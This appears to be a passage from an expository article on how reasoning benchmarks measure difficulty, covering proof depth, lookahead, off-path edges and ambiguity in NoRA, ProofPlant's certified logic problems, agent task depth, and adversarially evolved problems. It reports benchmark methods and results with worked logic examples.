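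It makes sense that these extra proofs didn't help much. In FLD×2, unlike in LogicGraph, the alternative proofs use the same premises, so a model still has to find all of those premises.

It is less clear why the extra routes should increase error. The kind of inference may be responsible instead. A chain of implications allows many groupings, while a proof built from other rules may allow only one, so gpt-oss could be worse at chains for reasons unrelated to the number of routes.

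For FLD×2, the label, the size of the smallest proof and whether that proof is shorter than the label together improved the prediction of both models' errors, even after accounting for universal facts. But these depth measures are so closely correlated that the regression can't show which of them matters.

### Paths that have to be combined

Some problems require a model to combine several lines of reasoning, which is what reasoning width was meant to measure. Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, tested this kind of reasoning with problems about regions in space and intervals in time. In the spatial problems, exactly one of eight relations, such as "apart", "bordering" or "partly overlapping", holds between any two regions.

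For example, region A lies inside region X and touches X's edge, and X borders region C, so A and C are either apart or bordering. A also borders region Y, which lies inside C and touches C's edge, so A either borders C, partly overlaps it or lies inside it. Neither the path through X nor the path through Y is enough to determine how A relates to C, but "bordering" is the only relation that both allow.

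The prompt included a table of what follows from each pair of relations. With paths of nine links, OpenAI's o3-mini got these scores on the spatial problems:

| Paths to combine | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 30% |

Guessing would give 12.5%. Each figure comes from 50 problems, so the margin of error is up to 14 points, but the fall from one path to three is far larger. Path length is the same in all three rows, so the number of links along a path cannot explain the decline. However, problems with more paths also contain more facts, and Khalid and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

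The number of paths predicted model error much less well once models had trained on such problems. Fine-tuned language models scored about the same with two, three or four paths. Khalid and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. If every link on a path but one is an equality between regions, the remaining link gives the answer, and the model can ignore the other paths. The fine-tuned models learned to find such paths but still did poorly on the hardest relations. As with the high-width problems in NoRA, many problems with several paths could be solved without combining them.

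### How far ahead a model has to look

A long path isn't hard to follow if there are no wrong turns. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the difficulty of path-finding problems by *lookahead*, the number of rounds of search needed to identify the correct next step. Each round extends the search by one link from every point found so far.

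In one example, the links are 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, and the task is to get from 5 to 6. The first round of search from 5 reaches 4 and 3. The second reaches 1 from 4 and 6 from 3, which shows that 3 is the right next step, so the lookahead is 2. In a chain without branches, the lookahead is 1 whatever the chain's length, because there is only one way to go.

On the hard problems in NLGraph, an older benchmark, o3-mini found a correct path 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96%, but these problems have an average lookahead below 2. On new graphs with a lookahead of up to 800, accuracy dropped abruptly to zero, mostly at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, and sooner when the start had more branches. The larger o3, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, found 10% of the paths when the start had two branches and none when it had more.

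When the researchers presented the same graphs as "if … then" statements and asked only for the next step of a proof, accuracy began to collapse at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. It levelled off near one half with two branches and one quarter with four, which is what random guessing would give.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may get much further before they fail. The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits, so the limits did not cause the failures. But graphs with a higher lookahead are also larger, and results on plain chains suggest that their longer descriptions matter. Accuracy also fell as the chains grew, even though the lookahead stayed at 1, and all models were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the links in path order. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the next link in a shuffled list.

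Rameshkumar and colleagues examined 20 failures in which R1 had wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a necessary link in the list. This resembles gpt-oss's reports of missing premises. Lookahead and the number of mandatory steps may predict errors partly because they measure how many facts a model has to find.

A count can also explain little of a model's error on ordinary problems if few of them exceed the model's limit. In a large knowledge graph drawn from Wikidata, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile.

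### Commands that depend on earlier output

For AI agents that work in a computer terminal, the usual measure of length is the number of turns. In each turn, the agent issues some commands and reads the output. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, distinguish two quantities:

- *Work* is the number of operations a task needs, which they estimate from the number of lines in a reference solution.
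- *Depth* is the number of turns that must happen one after another, because the agent has to read one output before it can choose the next commands.

Creating a hundred folders takes a lot of work but has a depth of 1, since one script can do it. Repairing a program has a higher depth when a new error appears after each fix.

A task's estimated depth is the smallest turn limit at which either of two models solved it, when the models were told they had at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns. In the four automatically generated datasets that were audited, 94% of the solved tasks had a depth of 3 or less, although the published turn counts for two of the datasets averaged about 12 and 16.

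Depth predicted how often other models failed. With work held constant, the rank correlation between depth and pass rate was −0.31 on 105 solved tasks from two human-curated benchmarks, and −0.49 on the tasks from one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the remaining variation that depth accounts for, about 10% and 24%. The number of turns a model took when given no limit added nothing once depth was known (correlation 0.06). Only tasks with both high work and high depth were clearly harder than the rest.

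However, this depth depends on which models succeed, not only on the task. Adding the second model lowered the estimate for 25% of the existing tasks it attempted. Chance failures can also raise the estimate. Suppose a task needs only one turn, but each model succeeds 30% of the time under any limit. With one run per model at each limit, both fail at the lowest limit 49% of the time, and the recorded depth is then too high. Tasks that models solve unreliably would therefore look deeper, which could by itself produce some of the correlation.

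### Off-path edges in NoRA

Of NoRA's four counts, the number of off-path edges is associated with the most severe failures. No network that Das and colleagues trained got more than 6% right on the off-path test sets with ambiguous facts, or more than 11% on those without. The best scores in the training range were 90% and 83%, respectively.

o3 showed a similar drop with all the rules in its prompt. On unambiguous stories, it was nearly perfect when there were no off-path edges, but it solved none of the problems with three off-path edges and a depth of 7. A missing rule therefore can't easily explain the failure.

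Das and colleagues repeated the tests with NoRA v1.1, which samples its problems more systematically, and with HetioNet, a dataset about diseases, genes and drugs. Most networks still did poorly on off-path reasoning. EpiGNN did better than the edge transformer on HetioNet's off-path test, although the edge transformer had done better on NoRA. The count reveals a weakness in the networks on both datasets, but it doesn't predict which network will do better.

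NoRA's off-path test sets also don't limit backtrack load, so backtracking may be part of what makes their problems hard. Exact-match scoring makes the failure look more complete than it is.

### A search for small problems that defeat a network

All these experiments start with a count and check whether it predicts errors. *Project Auto-World* instead searches for problems that an edge transformer gets wrong, then checks whether the known counts can explain the errors. The search uses the world rules of NoRA v1.1. Because a network can fail on a large graph simply due to its size, the paper limits the problems to five to eight entities, with roughly 13 to 24 facts.

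The problems come from samplers, programs that generate story graphs. For a sampler S and a network M, the difficulty is

difficulty(S; M) = 1 − E[ lowest probability that M gives to any true relation in a graph from S ]

where E is the average over graphs. A graph scores highly if the network badly underrates even one relation that follows from it.

The main search repeats four steps:

1. A language model sees two short programs that score possible facts, and writes a better one.
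2. The sampler builds a graph one fact at a time. At each step, it draws 20 random facts, scores them with the new program and adds the best.
3. The edge transformer judges the relations in eight such graphs, which gives an estimate of the difficulty.
4. Programs with a higher difficulty are more likely to serve as models for the next attempt.

After at most a few hundred attempts per search population, depending on the settings, the researchers retrain the network with some of the new problems and start again. They also tried two other approaches, both using Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model worked as an autonomous agent for 20 rounds, revising a single scoring program based on the network's results. In the other, it wrote complete samplers in a dialogue, without feedback from the network.

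### The "Unexplained" score

To measure how much the old counts explain, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the network would answer a query correctly. The classifier's only inputs were the query's depth, off-path edge count and backtrack load. They left out width because these worlds contain no ambiguity.

The "Unexplained" score compares the classifier with a baseline that knows only the network's overall accuracy:

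Unexplained = Σ log p_classifier(outcome) / Σ log p_baseline(outcome)

Each sum runs over all queries, and the outcome is whether the network was right or wrong. The score is 0 if the counts predict every outcome with certainty and 1 if they are no help.

Take four queries, of which the network gets two right, so the baseline gives every outcome a probability of 0.5:

| Network's answer | Classifier's probability of "right" | Probability of the actual outcome |
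|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The natural logarithms in the last column add up to −1.53. For the baseline, they add up to 4 × log 0.5 = −2.77. The score is 1.53 / 2.77 ≈ 0.55.

These are the scores for the network trained on NoRA and for a stronger one, trained on problems from many samplers:

| Test problems | NoRA-trained network | Stronger network |
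|---|---|---|
| NoRA, many off-path edges | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| NoRA, high depth | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Evolved by the main search | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Evolved against a stronger network | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Written by Claude in a dialogue | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Found by the autonomous agent | 0.76 | 0.79 |

If the network gets half the queries right, a score of 0.5 means that the classifier typically gives the actual outcome a probability of about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for the baseline. It does not mean that the counts explain half the errors. At a score of 0.77, the typical probability is only 0.59. The three counts are therefore useful on the test sets built around them but not much better than guessing on some of the new problems.

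The counts explain less of the error for the stronger network in every row. This is plausibly because the network has learned to handle problems that are hard only because of their depth or off-path edges, so its remaining errors have other causes. *Project Auto-World* suggests the same explanation for the evolved problems.

Two features of the analysis complicate the comparison. The researchers briefly trained every network on examples from NoRA's harder test sets before computing the scores, so the "NoRA-trained" network had been trained on more than the ordinary training set. The small graphs may also have a narrower range of depths and off-path edges, which could account for some of the difference between 0.5 and 0.77, because a count that hardly varies can't explain much of the error.

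### An off-path edge that the story does not state

Inspecting the evolved problems revealed an inference that the counts had missed. In one example with only five entities, the network has to infer that one person is another's grandfather, and the derivation depends on somebody in the story being female. The graph represents this fact as a loop from that person to herself, so it is not on the path between the two people in the query. NoRA's off-path edge count is still 0, because it includes only stated facts and the solver has to infer this one. Every network in that part of the analysis got the query wrong.

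The researchers therefore propose a new metric, the *off-path entailed edge count*, which counts the inferred off-path edges that a derivation uses. A simpler case shows the difference. Suppose Nadia is the mother of Omar and Omar is a parent of Petra, and the rules work through general relations:

1. Nadia is a parent of Omar, because she is his mother.
2. Nadia is female, because she is a mother.
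3. Nadia is Petra's grandparent.
4. Nadia is Petra's grandmother, because she is a female grandparent.

Both stated facts are on the path from Nadia to Petra, so the old count is 0. Step 2 adds an inferred loop, so the new count is 1. If there were a direct rule for the mother of a parent, the new count would also be 0, so the new count, unlike the old one, depends on how the rules are written.

Adding the new count to the classifier lowered the Unexplained score by a statistically significant amount for every network tested. However, the researchers both found and tested the pattern using evolved problems, so it may matter less in other problems.

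The autonomous agent found another source of difficulty, the number of relations in the answer. It favoured pairs of people connected by three or more relations. Exact-match scoring requires every relation to be right, so a network that judged each one correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get a set of four right only 66% of the time. None of the three counts includes the number of relations in the answer.

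### The same problems after different training

The difficulty of a sampler's problems also depends on what the network has seen before. The researchers trained separate edge transformers on problems from different samplers and tested each of them on all the others. This table gives the exact-match accuracy for six of the samplers, five written by Claude and one from the evolutionary search:

| Trained on | Atlas | Motif | Backward | Greedy | Template | Evolved |
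|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 92% | 59% | 26% | 2% | 28% | 16% |
| Motif | 58% | 96% | 43% | 19% | 32% | 24% |
| Backward | 4% | 9% | 99% | 10% | 13% | 8% |
| Greedy | 5% | 10% | 34% | 96% | 16% | 5% |
| Template | 1% | 3% | 6% | 26% | 98% | 1% |
| Evolved | 18% | 23% | 23% | 18% | 29% | 68% |

Motif builds graphs from small patterns that trigger particular rules, Backward starts from long derivations, and Atlas mixes several strategies. Greedy expands a family from a married couple, and Template fills in fixed family structures. (The evolved network faced problems from the next round of its own search, not from the sampler it had trained on.)

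The network trained on Atlas solves 2% of the Greedy problems and the one trained on Greedy solves 96%, although the problems' computed depth, off-path edges and backtrack load are the same for both networks. Training can also change which sampler's problems are harder, even between samplers that neither network trained on. The Greedy problems are harder than the Backward ones for the network trained on Atlas (2% against 26% solved) but easier for the one trained on Template (26% against 6%).

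Claude's samplers all select graphs for similar features that are assumed to make a problem hard, such as long chains of rules. But a network could learn to solve one sampler's long derivations almost perfectly and still fail on another's.

Variety in the training problems seems to have helped more than similarity to the test problems. A network trained on earlier rounds of the autonomous agent's problems got 15% right on the latest round, while the stronger network, trained on problems from many samplers but none from the agent, got 57%. However, the stronger network also trained on about five times as many examples.

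### Defining difficulty by pass rates

If proof counts miss so much, test makers could grade problems by how often models fail them. *Project Auto-World* does this during its search, and the method doesn't require anyone to know in advance why a problem is hard. A pass rate reflects the effects of wording, unfamiliar structures and large answer sets, which a proof count can leave out.

But the grade then depends on the models as much as on the problem. The Greedy problems would be "very hard" if the grades were based on the Atlas-trained network's results and "very easy" if they were based on the Greedy-trained network's. Grades can also go out of date after a single round of training. And if test makers keep only the problems that one model fails, that model will look worse than other models, even if it would have matched them on an unselected sample.

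Low pass rates can also come from bad problems. The researchers had to leave out two of Claude's samplers because they generated nonsensical worlds, which NoRA's constraints don't fully exclude. A search that rewards low pass rates can select such worlds unless something else rules them out.

Using many models makes the grades less dependent on any one of them. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Huang and colleagues used the average pass rate of 15 leaderboard submissions. But neither pass rates nor depths estimated from successful runs can rank the tasks that every model fails. Huang and colleagues' main test model solved only 54 of the 105 tasks in a set of deep tasks they built.

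Human judgement predicted pass rates surprisingly well in comparison. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the difficulty ratings that people gave the tasks they had written correlated with pass rates at −0.46, while labels assigned by automatic generators correlated with pass rates on their own tasks at only −0.07 to −0.11. People who knew the tasks could therefore anticipate some of the difficulty without running a model.

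## Building test problems that require what their label states

Test makers can build problems whose labels are accurate from the start, instead of grading finished problems by how often models fail them. Juran and colleagues wrote a program for this, ProofPlant, which outputs a problem only if every planned step is required under a stated set of rules.

### Why filtering is not enough

A simpler method would be to plant proofs as before and keep only the problems that pass the removal test. When Juran and colleagues planted proofs with eight rule applications, about half of the problems needed all of them. At 30 applications, the share was 5% in propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". It was 15% in monadic logic, which adds general statements such as "all tall people are big". A constant risk of failure per step would cause a similar decline, from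 52% of problems passing at eight steps to about 9% at 30.

Deleting distractors can't fix the remaining problems, because the shortcut is often inside the planted proof. In the chain from *a* to *f*, the planted proof needs the implications that a solver can merge.

Filtering is still practical at this size, taking about a quarter of a second per usable problem. But the usable share shrinks as proofs grow, and a filter can only keep the kinds of proof that the generator produces. Juran and colleagues sorted proofs into 140 classes by label, longest chain and number of points where chains meet. In each of five logics, ProofPlant produced proofs in all 140 classes, while ordinary generation covered between 78 and 88.

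### How ProofPlant works

The user requests a label, meaning that the facts prove the hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open. The user also chooses the rules or the shape of the proof, and any distractors. ProofPlant then works as follows:

1. It starts from the goal and picks a rule that could produce it. The rule's conditions become new goals, and the program repeats this until it has used the whole plan. The statements are still placeholders at this stage.
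2. Before adding a rule, it checks whether the rule would complete a fragment known to have a shortcut. If so, it tries another.
3. It replaces the placeholders with new symbols and adds the distractors. Some of these are near misses, which would reach the goal if they had one more premise.
4. A solver works out the label, and the removal test finds the mandatory steps.
5. If every planned step is mandatory and the proof has the requested shape, the program outputs the problem with a certificate.
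6. Otherwise, it finds the part of the proof that the shortcut bypasses, turns it into a general pattern, checks that the pattern always has a shortcut, and adds it to the list of forbidden fragments. Then it starts again.

The list for propositional logic begins with only six fragments. One is a modus ponens whose condition comes from another modus ponens. A solver with hypothetical syllogism can always merge the two implications instead, so the program has to discover this pattern only once.

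Juran and colleagues prove that if a planned proof contains a forbidden fragment, another proof always exists that avoids one of the planned steps. They construct it by replacing the fragment with a shortcut. Extra premises can't block the shortcut, because they only add conclusions. The theorem assumes that different placeholders stand for different things and that no rule application occurs twice in the proof. ProofPlant does not fully check these conditions, so it may reject some good problems. The incomplete check can't make it approve a bad one, because every finished problem still has to pass the removal test.

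The list therefore saves time, but the final test guarantees that a problem requires what its label states. Without the list, up to eight attempts per request produced a valid 30-step problem 56% of the time in propositional logic and 67% in monadic logic. With up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 98–99%, but each valid problem took 2 to 3.5 times as long as with the list. With the list, ProofPlant succeeded on 99–100% of requests for problems of 20 to 60 steps.

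ProofPlant's method rules out chains of modus ponens, the most familiar kind of multi-step argument, when the rule set includes hypothetical syllogism. Test makers who want such chains have to leave hypothetical syllogism out, but the step count may then be higher than the number of steps needed by a model that can merge implications.

### Nora, Kenji and Tara

Juran and colleagues give an example with five premises:

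- Either Nora is happy or Kenji is calm.
- Jonas studies law.
- If Tara drinks tea, then Grace is busy.
- Grace is not busy.
- If Jonas studies law, then, if Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired.

The goal is to show that Kenji is calm. Working backward from it gives the following plan:

| Goal | Rule | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kenji is calm | Exclude one side of an "or" | The premise about Nora and Kenji; *Nora is not happy* |
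| Nora is not happy | Take one half of an "and" | *Nora is not happy and Bob is tired* |
| Nora is not happy and Bob is tired | Modus ponens | *Tara does not drink tea*; *if she does not, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired* |
| If Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired | Modus ponens | The two premises about Jonas |
| Tara does not drink tea | Modus tollens | The two premises about Grace |

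The statements in italics become new goals, and the others are premises. The proof has five steps but only four levels, because the steps about Jonas and Tara are on the same level.

One application of modus ponens in the plan feeds another, but the two do not form the forbidden fragment because the first supplies the second's implication, not its condition. If the plan had derived "Tara does not drink tea" by modus ponens, from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, Tara does not drink tea", a solver could merge two implications and skip the conclusion about Tara, so ProofPlant would reject it.

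All five steps are mandatory, and the problem has exactly one minimal proof. It also meets Das and colleagues' definition of a hard ambiguous problem, because a solver has to use the "either … or" premise and rule out one of its options.

### What the certificate contains

The certificate for a problem lists the proof, the steps and premises that every proof needs, and any background facts. It also restates the question about the label in a standard format for automatic solvers.

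A separate program that shares no code with ProofPlant checks the certificate. It verifies each proof step and repeats the removal test. The result must exactly match the certificate's list of mandatory steps.

If the facts neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis, the certificate describes two situations that fit the facts, one where the hypothesis is true and one where it is false. For example, if we remove the premise that Grace is not busy, Tara might drink tea, Grace might be busy and Nora might be happy. Kenji could then be calm or not, and both situations fit the remaining premises. The checker can confirm this without a solver.

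Juran and colleagues ran the checker on 540 certificates from nine logics, and all of them passed. They then deliberately damaged certificates, for instance by altering a step or falsely listing one as mandatory. The checker caught every change that made a certificate invalid. The checker assumes that the rules are sound and that the translation into the solver's format is correct, which the researchers check separately. Nothing checks whether the English sentences express the formulas clearly, so a certified problem could still be worded as confusingly as FLD×2's "something".

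### Stitching problems together in NoRA v1.1

In the second version of NoRA, Das and colleagues repair the benchmark differently, by building each test problem from problems of the kind used in training. They repeatedly replace one edge of a graph with a larger piece that implies that edge. This technique comes from *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (2024), which introduced EpiGNN.

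Take two small training stories. In the first, Nadia is the mother of Omar and Omar is the father of Quentin, so Nadia is Quentin's grandmother. In the second, Xavier is the father of Yara and Yara is the sister of Zane, so Xavier is Zane's father. To stitch them together:

1. Delete "Omar is the father of Quentin" from the first story.
2. Rename Xavier, Yara and Zane in the second story as Omar, Petra and Quentin.
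3. Add the second story's facts to the first.

The result is the family story about Nadia and Quentin given at the beginning. A solver has to derive the deleted fact before using it. In Das and colleagues' example, combining two stories that each have two off-path edges produces one with four.

Stitching fixes two weaknesses of the original NoRA. Random sampling rarely produced very hard problems, whereas stitching can produce them on demand. Stitching also ensures that the training data contains all the pieces needed for every test problem, so a model that can recombine what it has learned should be able to solve every test problem.

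But stitching does not make the planned steps mandatory, because the added facts may combine with the old ones to give another route to the answer. NoRA bases the depth label on the shortest proof, so the label accounts for any shorter route, but several equally short proofs could still exist.

Das and colleagues also adjusted a few world rules to deal with shortcuts like o3's sibling rule. This brings the counts closer to what o3 does, but only for shortcuts someone has already noticed.

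NoRA v1.1 removes all ambiguous facts, so every problem has a width of 1. This avoids the faulty width measure without fixing it. It also means the new version can't be used to test whether a model can rule out impossible options. A repaired test would need stories whose answers depend on ruling out such options.

### Does training on certified problems help?

If mandatory steps teach a model to reason, certified problems should also make better training data. Juran and colleagues tested this mainly by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to predict labels. They measured *two-way accuracy*, which is how often the model gives the correct answer ("proved" or "contradicted") a higher probability than the opposite one, on problems where the facts settle the matter. A model can't raise this score by answering "neutral".

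Most of the apparent benefit of training on problems with more mandatory steps came from the negation cue in deep proofs. On the QMLTP test, training on these problems raised accuracy by 19 points where the cue gave the right answer and lowered it by 15 points where the cue was misleading. When the cue was balanced, 14 training runs on each set showed no detectable difference in two-way accuracy, even though nearly all the planted steps were mandatory in one set and an average of only 2.5 of 5.8 were mandatory in the other.

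The number of alternative proofs made little difference either, although problems with several proofs had far fewer mandatory steps (3.7 on average) than problems with one (6.6).

Making all the training problems deep had a clear effect, but a harmful one. The table shows how Qwen answered FLD×2 problems after training on different depths. All of these problems have a definite answer, so "neutral" is always wrong:

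| Mandatory steps in training problems | Answered "neutral" | Accuracy of the other answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2% | 64% |
| Equal shares of 1–3, 4–7 and 8 or more | 6% | 64% |
| 8 or more | 53% | 68% |

The model trained only on deep problems was no worse at telling proof from contradiction, but it abstained on half the problems. Results from such training varied widely between runs. Two other small models also did much worse on FLD×2 without shallow examples.

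This may be specific to training on labels. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* used reinforcement learning and found that greater training depth consistently extended the range of depths at which models could solve problems.

Certified problems did seem to be better training data when the model had to write proofs. Juran and colleagues counted an answer as grounded if it was correct and the premises cited in the proof were enough to establish it. On new monadic problems, 63% of answers were grounded after training on certified problems, compared with 30% after training on ordinary ones. For problems with 11 to 15 mandatory steps, the figures were 67% and 12%. However, the measure does not check the steps between the premises and the answer, and the advantage did not carry over to other benchmarks. On FLD×2, the model trained on ordinary problems did slightly better (20% against 17%).

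Models trained on mixtures of different kinds of certified problem also beat models trained on FLD×2-style data on most tests. But when the researchers replaced the derivation problems in such a mixture with uncertified ones, no test score changed significantly. The mixture's variety seems to have mattered more than the certificates. These experiments used small models and short training runs, so they don't establish how certified data would affect a frontier model.

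### Five checks on an ambiguous story

Test makers can look for many of these flaws without using ProofPlant. The story below, adapted from Das and colleagues' examples, shows how:

- Rob is Daisy's sibling.
- Rob is the brother of either Lee or Joe.
- Rob is a colleague of either Sean or Shah.
- Sean lives in Rome.
- Shah is underage.

As in NoRA, colleagues live in the same place and an underage person cannot be anyone's colleague. The story supports three queries:

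| Query | Answer | Width | Follows without the ambiguous facts? | Follows under every option, ignoring constraints? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is Daisy to Rob? | Sibling | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| What is Rob to Daisy? | Brother | 3 | No | Yes |
| What is Rob to Rome? | Living in | 2 | No | No |

Deleting the ambiguous facts and re-deriving the answer shows whether a query requires them. Daisy is still Rob's sibling without them, so the first query does not test ambiguity. It is best to delete the facts one at a time and then all together. If two ambiguous facts each provide a separate route to the answer, deleting either one alone changes nothing, and both would wrongly look irrelevant.

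**Trying each option without the constraints shows whether a query requires a solver to rule one out.** Rob is male whether he is Lee's brother or Joe's, so he is Daisy's brother either way. This query has the largest width of the three, but a solver can answer it without ruling anything out. Only the query about Rome requires a solver to rule out an option, because its answer does not follow if Shah is the colleague.

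**Recounting under a richer rule set.** If the story also said that Rob's wife lives in Rome, and the benchmark had no rule that spouses live together, the query about Rome would still pass the first two checks. But a language model may well assume that spouses live together, and with that rule the answer follows without the ambiguous facts. Extra rules can make a necessary step avoidable but can't make an avoidable step necessary, so test makers should add the everyday rules a model is likely to know.

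Scoring a simple baseline can show whether a problem requires the reasoning its label states. One such baseline ignores all constraints and predicts every relation that follows under at least one option. It gets all three queries right, including the one about Rome, because the Shah option doesn't suggest any other home. Adding that Shah lives in Paris fixes this. The baseline then predicts both "living in" and "not living in" for Rob and Rome, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong. A solver that excludes Shah still gets the right answer.

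Simple baselines can also expose flaws unrelated to proofs, such as a cue that gives away the label. ProofWriter did very well in the audit of mandatory steps. But one rule has a two-way accuracy of 94.5% on the version that Juran and colleagues used to test their trained models. The rule answers "contradicted" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation, and "proved" otherwise. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which provides a checklist for tests of AI agents, also recommends that benchmark makers report how trivial agents score.

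**Reporting the subset that passes.** An overall score can hide a small group of valid problems, as it did with the 390 hard ones in NoRA's Test-W. Test makers should report the size of this group and the accuracy on it, much as You and colleagues do for their certified belief questions and Gregucci and colleagues do for their rebalanced graph queries. For tasks that no model solves, *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) recommends also reporting whether the reference solution passes, whether an empty one fails, and whether models reached the intended difficulty. These checks help distinguish broken tasks from very hard ones.

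### What a certificate cannot guarantee

A certificate covers only the stated rule set, and a model may use other methods. The problem about Kenji shows how much this can matter. ProofPlant's rules do not allow a solver to make a temporary assumption, but a person or a language model can argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose Kenji is not calm. Then Nora is happy.
2. Jonas studies law, so if Tara did not drink tea, Nora would not be happy. Tara must therefore drink tea.
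3. Then Grace is busy, which contradicts the premise that she is not. So Kenji is calm after all.

This argument needs all five premises, but the only step it shares with the certified proof is the inference about Jonas. Anyone who can reason this way can avoid the other four "mandatory" steps.

A model can also reach a correct answer without the intended derivation. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined frontier models' answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Depending on the model, they attributed 8.2% to 44.1% of the correct answers to guessing, searching or similar shortcuts. These figures are rough estimates, because the automatic judge used to produce them agreed with human experts on only about 75% of solutions. In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root and tried the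 primes nearby. Multiplying the six primes confirms the answer, so this shortcut is sound, but it skips the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

Certificates can still help researchers study how a model reaches its answers, because they identify premises that the answer depends on. If a model gives the same answer after such a premise is removed, it can't have been relying on the proof. Juran and colleagues tested their trained models this way on groups of three problems: an original, a copy without one mandatory premise, and a copy with the hypothesis negated. Whatever the training mixture, no model got all three right in much more than a third of the groups. The models typically still answered "proved" when the premise was missing.
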